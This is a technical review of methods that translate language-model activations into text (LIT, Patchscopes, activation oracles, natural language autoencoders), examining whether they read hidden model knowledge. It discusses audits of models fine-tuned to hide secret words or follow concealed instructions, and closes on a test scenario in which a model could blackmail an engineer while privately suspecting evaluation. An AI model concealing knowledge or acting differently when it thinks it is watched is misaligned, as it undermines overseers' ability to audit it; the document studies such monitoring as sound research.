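| Question | Items | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 36 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
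| Sport an athlete plays | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average of the six tasks | | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

On Ministral 8B, a model from another family, the averages were 0.61 for LIT, 0.27 for Patchscopes and 0.68 for text only.

Li and colleagues write that neither method outperforms the baseline. That is true of the averages, but LIT did significantly better than the baseline on both questions about athletes, which make up two thirds of the items. If every item counted equally, LIT would score 71% and the baseline 66%. Part of that lead may come from the scoring, because an answer had to appear within 20 tokens and LIT had learned to answer briefly.

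LIT's score of 0.79 is strong evidence that it used the activations, even though the text-only score was high. LIT never received the text, so without the activations it could not have known which country a question about currency referred to. Its answers were specific and usually true, but a reader who had the text could have got most of them from an ordinary language model.

Even so, the wording of the question could override the activations. In one example, the text was about a New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and LIT correctly named the New Zealand dollar. It also rejected the forint when the question was worded to suggest that currency doubtfully. But when the wording was that the currency must be the shekel, LIT answered that it was "indeed the Shekel".

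### Answering from reconstructed text

The second experiment tested whether text inversion could explain the verbalizers' scores. Li and colleagues trained separate models to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 activations, using 8.8 million passages from web pages. They then gave the reconstruction and the question to a language model that had no access to the activations.

Reconstructions from the activations of every token, as in LIT, were almost word-perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original wording. The best reconstruction model scored only 13 when given a single activation, as in Patchscopes. Its output kept the general sense but lost the details. "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", and the sister of Percy and Eric Snow became the sister of Michael and Joe Swan.

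An ordinary Llama 3 that answered from the full reconstructions averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. It did worse on the two questions about athletes and better on the one about food. Training it on LIT's questions, with text instead of activations, did not close the gap on athletes. Its score for naming an athlete's sport fell from 0.76 to 0.39, so practice with such questions is unlikely to explain LIT's lead there.

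From single activations, the best combination of reconstruction and ordinary Llama 3 averaged about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes, which had many attempts per question. When Li and colleagues limited Patchscopes to one activation and one insertion point, its average fell to about 0.1, and reconstruction did better on five of the six tasks.

These results show that the activations contain enough of the text to answer most of the questions, but not that LIT or Patchscopes works by recovering the text.

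### Invented people

To find out whose knowledge the verbalizers report, Li and colleagues needed facts that the target knew and the verbalizer did not. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. For each person, other language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews, and the researchers fine-tuned the target on these texts. The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions:

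- **Original:** the facts match what the name suggests. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- **Shuffled:** the names and facts are the same, but in different combinations. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing.
- **Fantasy:** the names and facts are all made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The target then processed "My name is" followed by one of the names, and the verbalizer completed phrases such as "The country of origin for". The text contains only the name, so an accurate answer on the shuffled or fantasy version should come only from what the target had learned. The next table averages Llama 3's scores over the six attributes.

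| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the original version, LIT seems to read the target's knowledge, naming the right country 72% of the time, twice as often as the text-only baseline. The gap was wider with Ministral, where LIT scored 100% and the baseline 3%. But that baseline was weak because Ministral often refused to answer or used up its 20 tokens on small talk. From these two scores alone, a researcher could have concluded that LIT had privileged information.

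The shuffled version rules that out. LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3% with Llama 3 and 1% with Ministral. Li and colleagues then scored the same kind of output against the original facts, which this target model had never been taught. For 94% of the Llama 3 activations, LIT named the country that the person's name suggested.

LIT must have been using the activations, since it could not otherwise have known the name. What the target had learned about the people apparently made no difference. LIT gave the original country 72% of the time when the target had learned the original facts, compared with 94% when the target had learned conflicting ones. None of the other five attributes showed a clear benefit from the target's training either.

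Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer answered from its own knowledge. That is plausible, but both models started out as Llama 3. The target would have associated Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan before the fine-tuning, and that association may have remained in its activations. The experiment shows that LIT did not report the new facts, but it doesn't show whether the old ones came from the verbalizer or the target.

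On the fantasy version, both methods scored zero on every attribute, although the target had learned many of the facts. When Li and colleagues asked it directly, its accuracy ranged from 50% for board games to 92% for music genres. (In December 2025, *Activation Oracles* reported that more broadly trained verbalizers could recover some fine-tuned biographical facts that were absent from the text.)

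### When only the verbalizer knows the facts

Li and colleagues next taught invented facts to the verbalizer as well. They created 200 fictional people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, and trained the target on all 200. They trained the verbalizer on facts about 160 of them and asked it questions about the other 40. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on the target's activations for the 160 people and tested it on the same 40.

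They then kept the trained verbalizer but replaced the target with an ordinary Llama 3 that had no information about these people. A verbalizer that only reported information from the target should have scored zero.

| Attribute | Patchscopes, target knows | Patchscopes, target does not | LIT, target knows | LIT, target does not | Linear probe, target knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
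| Food | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Music genre | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Sport | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Board game | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Patchscopes scored higher on five of the six attributes when the target knew nothing. LIT scored higher on two, lower on two, and the same on the other two. Most of the differences are too small to interpret, because an accuracy of 25% on 40 people has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. But the verbalizers clearly didn't need the target's knowledge to reach scores like these.

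It is less clear where the correct answers came from. Li and colleagues attribute them to the verbalizer's knowledge. But when the target knew the facts, the test covered people the verbalizer had never encountered, so it could not have remembered anything about them. When the target didn't know them, the verbalizer knew the names, according to the paper, so it should have done much better from memory. Before its training as a verbalizer, the same model could recall 97% of the sports and 93% of the foods it had learned, but LIT reached only 26% and 45%.

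A simpler explanation for both cases is that the verbalizer may have learned which ten sports exist in the fantasy world and guessed among them. One guess among ten equally common answers is right 10% of the time, and a guess could be right more often if some answers are more common. Patchscopes would need only three or four different sports among its many outputs to score 30% to 40%, roughly what it scored. Shuffling the activations between people would test this, since a verbalizer that was only guessing would score just as well afterward.

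In an additional experiment with the shuffled facts, an ordinary Llama 3 verbalizer was right about 2% to 3% of the time at most layers, whether or not the target had learned the facts. When both target and verbalizer had learned them, accuracy was 19% to 35%. This experiment has a similar gap because its results table leaves out an ordinary target paired with a verbalizer that had learned the facts, which would show how accurate the verbalizer is on its own.

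### How much the scores can prove

Patchscopes scores are hard to compare with anything else because of the number of attempts. Llama 3 has 32 layers, so each activation produces 32 answers, and one correct answer is enough. If each answer has a probability q of being right by luck and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)³².

If a single guess is right 2% of the time, at least one of 32 independent guesses will be right 48% of the time. Li and colleagues tested this effect on the shuffled people by prompting an ordinary Llama 3 with the text alone 32 times, again counting one correct answer as a success. Its score rose from 3% with a single attempt to 19% on sports, and from 0% to 19% on board games. Patchscopes had scored 24% and 27%, so most of its apparent success on these two attributes could be luck.

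Patchscopes' scores were also unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the same test on the six sets of facts one item at a time instead of in parallel, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49, which they attribute to a lack of determinism in the method. Because this change alone can shift the average by 11 points, a difference of a few points between Patchscopes and a baseline means little.

Repeated attempts can only raise a score, so they cannot explain the zeros on the fantasy people. The verbalizer may have scored zero because it ignored the activation, or because it used the activation to recover the name but found no fact to report. The fact may also have been present in a form the verbalizer could not interpret, or the verbalizer may have been unable to produce an unfamiliar word such as "Veloria".

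The linear probe makes the second explanation more plausible. The target had learned most of the facts about the 200 fantasy people, apart from their countries, yet the probe averaged only 25%. The activations came from the sentence "My name is", which the target can process without retrieving someone's favourite drink. A fact can be in a model's weights without being in the activations for a particular sentence, and a verbalizer that receives only those activations can't report it.

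But the probe was weak. The researchers trained it to predict ten categories using data from 160 people, with activations of 4,096 numbers each, and stopped after five iterations. A better probe might have found more. Without a method that recovers the facts from these activations, the verbalizers' low accuracy does not show that they missed information they could have extracted.

The results for the original and shuffled people are more informative than a score of zero, which only shows that the right answer did not appear. For these people, LIT gave specific answers, and they followed the names rather than the facts the target had learned.

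### Questions on which the models disagree

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose using questions that the target and the verbalizer answer differently when given the same text. If the verbalizer switched to the target's answer after receiving the target's activations, that would suggest it had read the answer from them. Recovering the input text from the activations should not be enough to cause the switch, because the verbalizer gives its own answer when it has the text. Suitable questions could come from fine-tuning the target on new facts, or from pairing models whose training data end at different dates.

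Two models from different families would also disagree often, but this pairing worked poorly in the paper. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to verbalize Llama 3's activations, it got 0% accuracy on currencies, while a Llama 3 verbalizer got 79%. Asked about a text in which a battalion gave up a position in Vietnam, Ministral named Australia as the country of origin of a new species of butterfly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate.

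A switch in answers also has to be compared with a baseline, since a verbalizer may change its answer just because activations give it less detail than text. Suppose it gives the target's answer to 40 of 100 such questions. If it still gives those answers to 15 of them when the activations come from a copy of the target without the new facts, only the other 25 reflect what the target had learned. Both copies would have to process identical text, and the researchers would need to confirm that the activations contained the fact.

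Even a verbalizer that passed might not convey privileged information in Li and colleagues' strict sense, because anyone could get the same answer by asking the target. The same is true of PersonaQA, where the fine-tuned target stated many of the invented facts when prompted. To meet the strict definition, a verbalizer must convey something the target does not reveal when asked, such as the words that Torrielli and colleagues' models had learned to conceal.

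## December 2025 to mid-2026: activation oracles and text inversion

LIT learned from a single kind of question, and Li and colleagues found that its answers followed the names in the text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on a wider mix of tasks and tested them on questions unlike any in their training. Each oracle is a fine-tuned copy of its target model (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B or Claude Haiku 3.5).

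The open-weight oracles learned from about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and predicts the words just before or after it. Another 336,000 are yes/no questions about a text, such as "Is this statement true?" The remaining 64,000 are Pan and colleagues' questions about the instructions the target received.

An oracle's prompt contains a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, followed by the actual question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own vector h at the placeholder:

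h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The added vector therefore always has the same length as h, whatever the length of v. This keeps training stable, but it also means that an oracle cannot respond to anything the target encodes only in an activation's length.

### Four audits

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on four audits, in which the auditor must find out what fine-tuning taught a model. They compared the oracles with white-box methods, which use the model's internals, and black-box methods, which use only its text.

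| Audit | What the auditor must find | Oracle | Best white-box baseline | Best black-box baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word that the model hints at but never writes | 21% | 4% | No better than the oracle |
| User Gender | The user's gender, which the model denies knowing | 97% | Lower | No better than the oracle |
| Secret Side Constraint | A hidden instruction that the model follows | 59% | 52% | Better than the oracle |
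| Misalignment | The topic of harmful training data | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 | Slightly lower |

The Taboo result is good evidence that the oracle read something from the activations. The audit used 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each with a different secret word, and gave them the same prompts, such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" An oracle that ignored its activations would be equally likely to name a given word for every copy. If each answer names one word, the probabilities of naming each of the 20 words add up to at most 1, so its average accuracy could not exceed 5%. The oracle scored 21%, and since the prompts were the same, the information must have come from the copies' weights.

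The Secret Side Constraint audit is less convincing because the prompt contains the hidden instruction in base64, a standard encoding. An oracle could recover the encoded text and decode it, but so could anyone with the prompt.

In the misalignment audit, the oracle received the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same request for a joke. This removes most of what the request contributes. A GPT-5 agent then read the oracle's descriptions and guessed the topic of the fine-tuning data. A score of 2 meant that it had found the topic, such as risky financial advice. That was close to the best possible score, because only one of the six models behaved badly outside its topic. But the agent could also question the models directly, and agents limited to questioning scored only slightly lower.

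The oracles could also recover some facts about people that were learned in fine-tuning. On a rebuilt version of the shuffled PersonaQA, where the text contains only a name, the open-weight oracles gave the right fact about 14% of the time and the Claude oracle 35%, compared with about 5% for untrained open-weight verbalizers. Many of the answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people, so guessing the same answer for everyone would not explain the scores.

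*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) later reported much higher scores on secret words. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words and took activations from their replies. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the word 93% of the time when the copies were giving hints. Because a reader might guess the word from the text of the hints, the researchers also used replies with controlled, uninformative wording and replies to unrelated requests. For copies that were trained only on the word game and that would give hints, the oracle averaged 94% across all five kinds of reply. If the five count equally, it scored at least 70% on each, because no score can exceed 100%.

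Bersia and Gaintseva also trained oracles on the activations of the word-hiding copies. They expected each oracle to become especially good at finding the word hidden by the copy it was trained on, but it got worse. Exact recovery fell to 35%, compared with 71% for oracles trained on copies hiding a different word. Simple classifiers could still find the word in the oracle's internal vectors, so the oracle received the information but didn't use it in its answer, possibly because the word was present throughout training, whatever the question, and so never helped to predict the right answer.

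### Why the training encourages text inversion

Most of the training examples teach text inversion directly, because the oracle has to reconstruct the words around an activation. The other tasks still allow text inversion. For example, given the activations for a whole film review, an oracle can recover the review and judge its tone as any language model would. Karvonen and colleagues knew about this problem and used a single activation in two thirds of the classification examples.

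The answers used in training also describe the text more than the target. The answer to "Is this statement true?" comes from a dataset, so if the target represented a false statement as true, an oracle that accurately reported this would be marked wrong. And because every training activation came from the unmodified target, no example required the oracle to tell two models apart on the same text.

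Anthropic's summary of *Activation Oracles* describes a related risk. A target model might register several details about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle could read those details from the activations, make the inference itself, and report it as the target's.

### Same tokens, different state

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli and colleagues, March 2026) evaluated the released Qwen3 oracles on more ordinary tasks. One test kept the probed words fixed and changed the text before them in the target model's input.

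They wrote 25 problems, each in a complete and an incomplete version. In one, the complete version gave a swimming pool's length and width, while the incomplete version gave only its floor area. They took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the target's written reasoning and asked the oracle whether the target was missing information. It answered yes for 59% of phrases from the complete problems and 78% of those from the incomplete ones.

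This gap could have come from the target's state or from differences between the phrases, so the researchers inserted the phrases from the complete problems into the target's reasoning about the incomplete ones. The oracle then answered yes 57% of the time, and in 53 of 54 cases it gave the same answer as for the complete problem. So the gap seems to have come from the wording of the phrases. According to the main text of the post, the oracle never identified what was missing, although the post's summary counts one success.

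With only 54 cases, the true share of changed verdicts could be as high as about 10%. The comparison also counted verdicts, not probabilities, so it would miss a shift too small to change a verdict. And a phrase like "No, because it's a" may not carry information about a missing measurement. A stronger test would first show, for example with a probe, that the activations contain that information.

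The arithmetic test, in which "10" and "12" kept recurring for unrelated problems, leaves a similar question open. The post gives results for only four problems, and the activations came from the middle layer, where the target model may not yet have computed the answer. The oracle may therefore have had no answer to read, but it still gave a specific number instead of indicating that.

Other answers had little to do with the problem. While the target was reasoning about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described uncertainty about the number of fish in a pond and mentioned eggs laid by hens. More often, its answers were too vague to be wrong, and a judge model rated 49.4% of the answers to 77 probes as generic.

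### Editing the text upstream

Reasoning models sometimes stop and recheck their work, often after writing "Wait". Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 such moments where the reason was not obvious from the preceding text and asked the oracle about them. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

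They then took cases the oracle had got right and edited the target's earlier reasoning to give it a different reason to stop, but left the probed tokens unchanged. In one case, the target used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edited version checked only the last digit. The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to uncertainty "beyond the last digit". But the words "units digit" appeared just before the probed tokens.

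This was typical. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight of 15 edited cases, and all eight answers repeated a keyword from just before the probe. Of the other seven answers, five did not change and two changed but were wrong.

The eight correct updates show that the oracle was using the target's activations. The probed tokens were the same in both versions, so the oracle could only have got the new keyword from the activations. The target's attention layers had carried it there. Judged by the four questions from the start of this report, these answers depend on the vector, are fairly specific and are true, but they add nothing for someone who can read the previous sentence. The experiment had only 15 cases, all chosen because the oracle had been right before the edit, so it can't show how often this happens in general.

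### Oracles without activations

Jakkli and colleagues also asked the Qwen3 oracles what their target was concealing about Falun Gong, the Tiananmen protests and the detention of Uyghurs, with three questions on each topic. The answers revealed censorship in five of nine cases with activations and in seven without them. An ordinary Qwen that read the conversation revealed it in five.

Two cases out of nine are too few to show that activations made the answers worse, but a revealing answer was clearly not evidence that the oracle had read them. The researchers suggest that training an oracle to answer questions about hidden instructions also weakens its learned habit of avoiding these subjects.

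The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running future oracles without activations as a standard check. But an oracle always received activations in training, so it may behave differently without them. Elazar and colleagues noted the same weakness for deleted premises. Using activations from an unrelated text instead would be fairer.

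### Where the oracles beat a text baseline

The oracle did better at choosing among four possible reasons why a target changed course. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the probed tokens. There were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

The oracle was also better than a text baseline at predicting neighbouring tokens in the target's reasoning. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.38 for the next tokens and 0.45 for the previous ones, compared with 0.30 and 0.20 for a language model given the same short segment. Its advantage was larger on the previous tokens, which it had learned to recover and the baseline had not seen. This is good evidence that the oracle reads its activations, though the information it gets from them is the nearby text.

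The steering experiment is harder to explain by text inversion. Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" vector to the target's activations while it answered a question about its day. The reply was almost the same as without the vector, and a language model that read it found no change. But the oracle described the target as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". The experiment tested only one concept, and a vector added from outside may be easier to read than a model's ordinary activations. Fine-tuning on a narrow task may leave a constant trace similar to an added vector, which would help explain why the oracles did much better on secret words than on reasoning.

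The results on sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user, are less clear. Jakkli and colleagues used ten prompts with a hint about the user's opinion and ten without, and report an AUC of 0.60 for the oracle, where 0.5 is chance. If each prompt contributed one reply, the standard error is about 0.13. A probe reached 0.77, but on its own training data.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) ran their own version of this test in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. The original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, because it nearly always answered "No", but its AUC was 0.83. Its probability of answering "Yes" was usually higher for sycophantic replies, but rarely high enough to change the answer. They argue that this tendency to answer "No" largely explains the earlier near-chance results. That may be true of accuracy, but Jakkli and colleagues reported AUCs, and a constant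 preference for "No" lowers an AUC only if it is calculated from the final answers. Both studies used the same dataset, but the earlier sample was so small that chance could account for much of the gap between their results.

### Training a better oracle

Bauer and colleagues changed the training in four ways. The largest improvement came from replacing Pan and colleagues' questions. Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a record of the target's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The oracle then received only those activations. This was meant to make text inversion less useful, although some of the questions may still have been easy to answer from the text.

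They also took the context-prediction texts from the target's own reasoning instead of web pages, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, and doubled the strength of the injected vector. To measure the results, they built AObench, a set of 11 tests, including ones on secret words, number prediction and missing information.

| Measure | Original training | All four changes |
|---|---|---|
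| AObench average (0 is chance) | 0.244 | 0.435 |
| Specificity of answers (0 is chance) | 0.076 | 0.205 |
| Avoiding hallucinations | 68.8% | 84.6% |

The new questions alone raised the average to 0.310, and the change of texts alone raised it to 0.274. Bauer and colleagues nevertheless call the capability gains marginal and say that the oracles still hallucinate often.

One AObench test gives the oracle identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. The researchers report a significant improvement on this test, which suggests that the new oracles respond more to what came before the probed tokens. But the eight correct updates in the editing experiment would also pass, so the test doesn't distinguish an oracle that reads the target's wider state from one that reads only an earlier keyword.

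The number of activations also matters. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a target model was about to change course, it scored 1.26 out of 5 from one activation and 2.10 from the last 50. With 50, it beat Qwen3-8B given the full text, although the oracle had been trained on such questions and Qwen3-8B had not. In a similar test, Jakkli and colleagues had supplied activations from only a few tokens, which may have made the oracle look worse than it was.

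In a footnote, Bauer and colleagues describe a fairer comparison from early in the project, in which they trained a model on the same questions with all of the preceding text and no activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, though they are too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence. If the result held up, activations would offer no advantage for monitoring a model whose text is available. It still would not show that oracles only invert text. The text-only model is a copy of the target, so it computes much the same activations as it reads and could learn to report them. An oracle would also still be useful for finding out what a particular activation contains, or for auditing a model whose weights differ from its own.

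### When the default answer is "apple"

The oracle's "10" closely resembles results from experiments where a model reports on its own activations. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) told Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them. They then added a vector for one of 821 concepts to the model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

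Both models sometimes detected the injection. Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts it named, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The word makes up about 0.003% of the words in a large collection of film and television subtitles.

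"Apple" seems to be part of Qwen's prior for questions of this kind. When prompted only to "Name a word", Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%. The other wrong answers tended to be more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it.

The timing of the answers supports this. Wrong concepts appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while correct ones appeared later, after about 43 words on average for one layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen reported injections about as often but mentioned the right concept less often, at least for injections in the later layers. Some correct answers may therefore have come from the vector pushing the model's words towards the concept as it wrote, rather than from the model identifying the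 concept.

The detection is not entirely reliable. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But at one of the better settings, an injection also made Qwen claim, 29% of the time, that it felt as though it had hands.

Comparing against a run without the vector would be misleading here. The answer changes from "no" to "apple" when a vector is present, so it depends on the injection, but often not on which concept the researchers injected. Only swapping one concept's vector for another's would reveal that.

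Other models rely less on defaults. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on 500 concepts. The model detected 38.2% of the injections on average. When it detected one, it named the concept between 47% and 66% of the time, with 66% for the concepts it detected most reliably. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), the same model detected and named 34.7% of injected concepts, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injections but named only 3.3%.

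Default answers also limit the popular method of estimating an oracle's confidence by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. On secret words, Bauer and colleagues found that a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the 19.4% of cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right. Torrielli and colleagues, studying four oracles, likewise found that agreement among 20 answers gave the best-calibrated confidence for free-text answers, whereas the oracles' own numerical confidence ratings were useless. But an oracle that answers "10" to every arithmetic problem also produces perfect agreement, so agreement is evidence that an oracle reads the activations only if its answer changes when the activations come from somewhere else.

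## May to August 2026: natural language autoencoders and scoring by reconstruction

Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which needs no such answers and trains a verbalizer and a reconstructor together. Chalnev independently developed a similar method. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* reports that this method's outputs were often plausible but were usually guesses about the text around the activation.

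### From activation to text and back

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. For the Claude models, that layer is two-thirds of the way through the model.

Training begins with a warm start, because a verbalizer writes nonsense when it first receives an activation in place of a word. The researchers cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next, ending with the role of the last token. The verbalizer learns to write Claude's summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the summary. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the target was computing. The FVE after this stage is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

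Reinforcement learning follows. Each step has four parts:

1. The verbalizer receives a batch of activations, each inside the same fixed prompt, and writes several explanations of each.
2. The reconstructor turns every explanation e into an estimate r(e) of the activation v.
3. The reconstructor's weights change to reduce the squared error ‖v − r(e)‖².
4. The verbalizer's weights change to make explanations with a small error more likely. The reward is the negative logarithm of the error.

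Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also subtract a penalty,

β · KL(p(e | v) ‖ p₀(e | v)),

where p₀ is the verbalizer's distribution over explanations just after the warm start and β sets the strength. The penalty makes it costly to write anything that the warm-started verbalizer would have been unlikely to write. As Šekrst and Geld point out, reconstruction does not require readable English, so readability depends on the warm start and the penalty. In some early runs without a warm start, the explanations degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. At no stage does anything check whether a claim is true.

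One detail of the set-up is itself a test of dependence. The researchers scale each activation to a fixed length α before inserting it in the prompt, and the verbalizer is sensitive to the choice of α. To choose it, they ran the warm start at several values, once with the correct summaries and once with randomised ones, and took the value with the largest gap:

(loss with randomised summaries) − (loss with correct summaries).

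A verbalizer trained on randomised summaries can learn their style and most common topics, but nothing from the vector. Its loss therefore measures how well the prior does alone, and the gap measures how much the vector helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the gap an imperfect guide, because a large α also shifts the loss at the start of training. The gap also measures only how well the verbalizer predicts Claude's summaries of the text.

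### What a score above 0 proves

The formula for the FVE, with v̄ as the mean activation, is

FVE = 1 − E‖v − r(e)‖² / E‖v − v̄‖².

Suppose that the explanations are independent of the activations. The reconstructor's error expands to

E‖v − r(e)‖² = E‖v − v̄‖² + E‖v̄ − r(e)‖² + 2E[(v − v̄) · (v̄ − r(e))].

If the explanations are independent of the activations, the last average splits into E[v − v̄] · E[v̄ − r(e)], which is zero because its first factor is zero. The middle term is never negative, so the error is at least as large as the error from always predicting the mean, and the FVE cannot exceed 0, however good the reconstructor is. An FVE above 0 therefore proves that the explanations depend on the activations. The verbalizer's prompt never changes, so the information cannot have come from the prompt.

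The proof concerns averages over all possible pairs of activation and explanation, so the FVE on a small test set can be slightly above 0 by chance. A reconstructor tested on explanations it was trained on might also have memorised which activation went with which. The test therefore needs many new pairs. With enough of them, chance is not a plausible explanation for values of 0.6 to 0.8.

### How invented details can score 0.80

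Given an explanation e, the best possible reconstructor outputs E[v | e], the average of the activations v that lead to e. Its FVE is the share of the variance that lies between explanations rather than within them.

Suppose that the topic of a text accounts for 80% of the variance in a collection of activations. A verbalizer names the topic correctly but generates every name, number and quotation at random. The reconstructor can ignore these details and output the average activation for the topic, which gives an FVE of 0.80. The verbalizer would score the same if it gave only the topic. Like mutual information, the FVE depends on the collection. If all the texts shared one topic, the same verbalizer and reconstructor would score 0.

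Variance is also a poor measure of importance. If a fact accounts for 0.5% of the variance, leaving it out of the explanation lowers the FVE by at most 0.005, even if the fact is that the target model suspects it is being tested.

Nor can a high FVE show that the words have their ordinary meaning. Denamganaï gives a short proof. Let σ be any one-to-one rewriting of explanations, such as one that swaps Alice and Bob throughout. If the verbalizer applies σ and the reconstructor first undoes it, the result is

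r(σ⁻¹(σ(e))) = r(e),

so every reconstruction score stays the same while a human reader receives different claims. The KL penalty works against such a change during training, because the warm-started verbalizer would rarely have written the swapped version. But it can only hold the verbalizer to whatever the warm start taught, true or false.

### Tests for hidden codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also shuffled the bullet points of their explanations. Shuffling lowered the FVE only slightly, as did paraphrasing and translation, and the drops did not grow during training. These results make a code based on word choice or order unlikely.

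Cutting each explanation to two or three sentences also lowered the FVE substantially, as did rewriting it to be coherent, which removed contradictory claims. The researchers expected both drops because both changes remove information. But when two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, so the second drop may mean that some false claims were helping the reconstructor. The rewriting could also have removed true claims.

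Editing single words in an explanation tests its meaning more directly. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 received a system prompt with a function that rewarded even numbers, then a request for an odd number. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in explanations of one activation and steered the model with the difference, as in the edit from "rabbit" to "mouse". Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector.

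If the pair had privately used "rewarded" to mean something else, this edit would probably not have had the expected effect. The edit also did not mention odd numbers, so it cannot have worked just by making a particular word more likely. However, Opus 4.6's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably with the public version of the model. Šekrst and Geld add that the result shows a causal link between the state and the choice, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. A representation of the instructions would respond to the edit the same way.

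### Which claims are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues next checked what each explanation claimed about the text that Opus 4.6 had been reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims and judged whether the text supported them, though it occasionally made mistakes.

Claims about themes were true more often than claims about named people or things, or about details such as quotations. Most false claims were related to the text. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the FVE rose and the writing got worse. Scores improved, though sometimes only a little, on five tests of whether explanations conveyed known facts, such as a user's occupation. The score on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five.

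They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, it worsened most when the deleted claim was true, less when it was false but related, and least when it was false and unrelated. The pattern was too noisy to identify which claims in a particular explanation were true.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the deletion results reflect closeness to the text and not truth. If the reconstructor responded to truth as such, related and unrelated falsehoods would do equally badly. Instead, a false claim about the right dynasty helps more than one about cookery, because it points to a nearby region of activation space. They also note that every deleted claim concerned the input text, so the experiment did not test claims about what the model was thinking. (Later researchers, including Dingeto, reversed claims instead of deleting them.)

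Claims that the verbalizer repeated across tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers tested this by running the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text and counting how many of the earlier explanations contained each claim from the final one. Repetition is useful in practice but has two possible weaknesses. Themes may recur more often than details, in which case repetition partly measures vagueness. And a verbalizer that associates a topic with a particular name could repeat that name at every token, just as the activation oracle kept answering "10".

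### Three manipulations of evaluation awareness

Anthropic mainly uses NLAs to find thoughts that a model does not put into words, especially the suspicion that it is being tested. In a simulation where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the model's written reasoning did not mention this suspicion, but an NLA explanation included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

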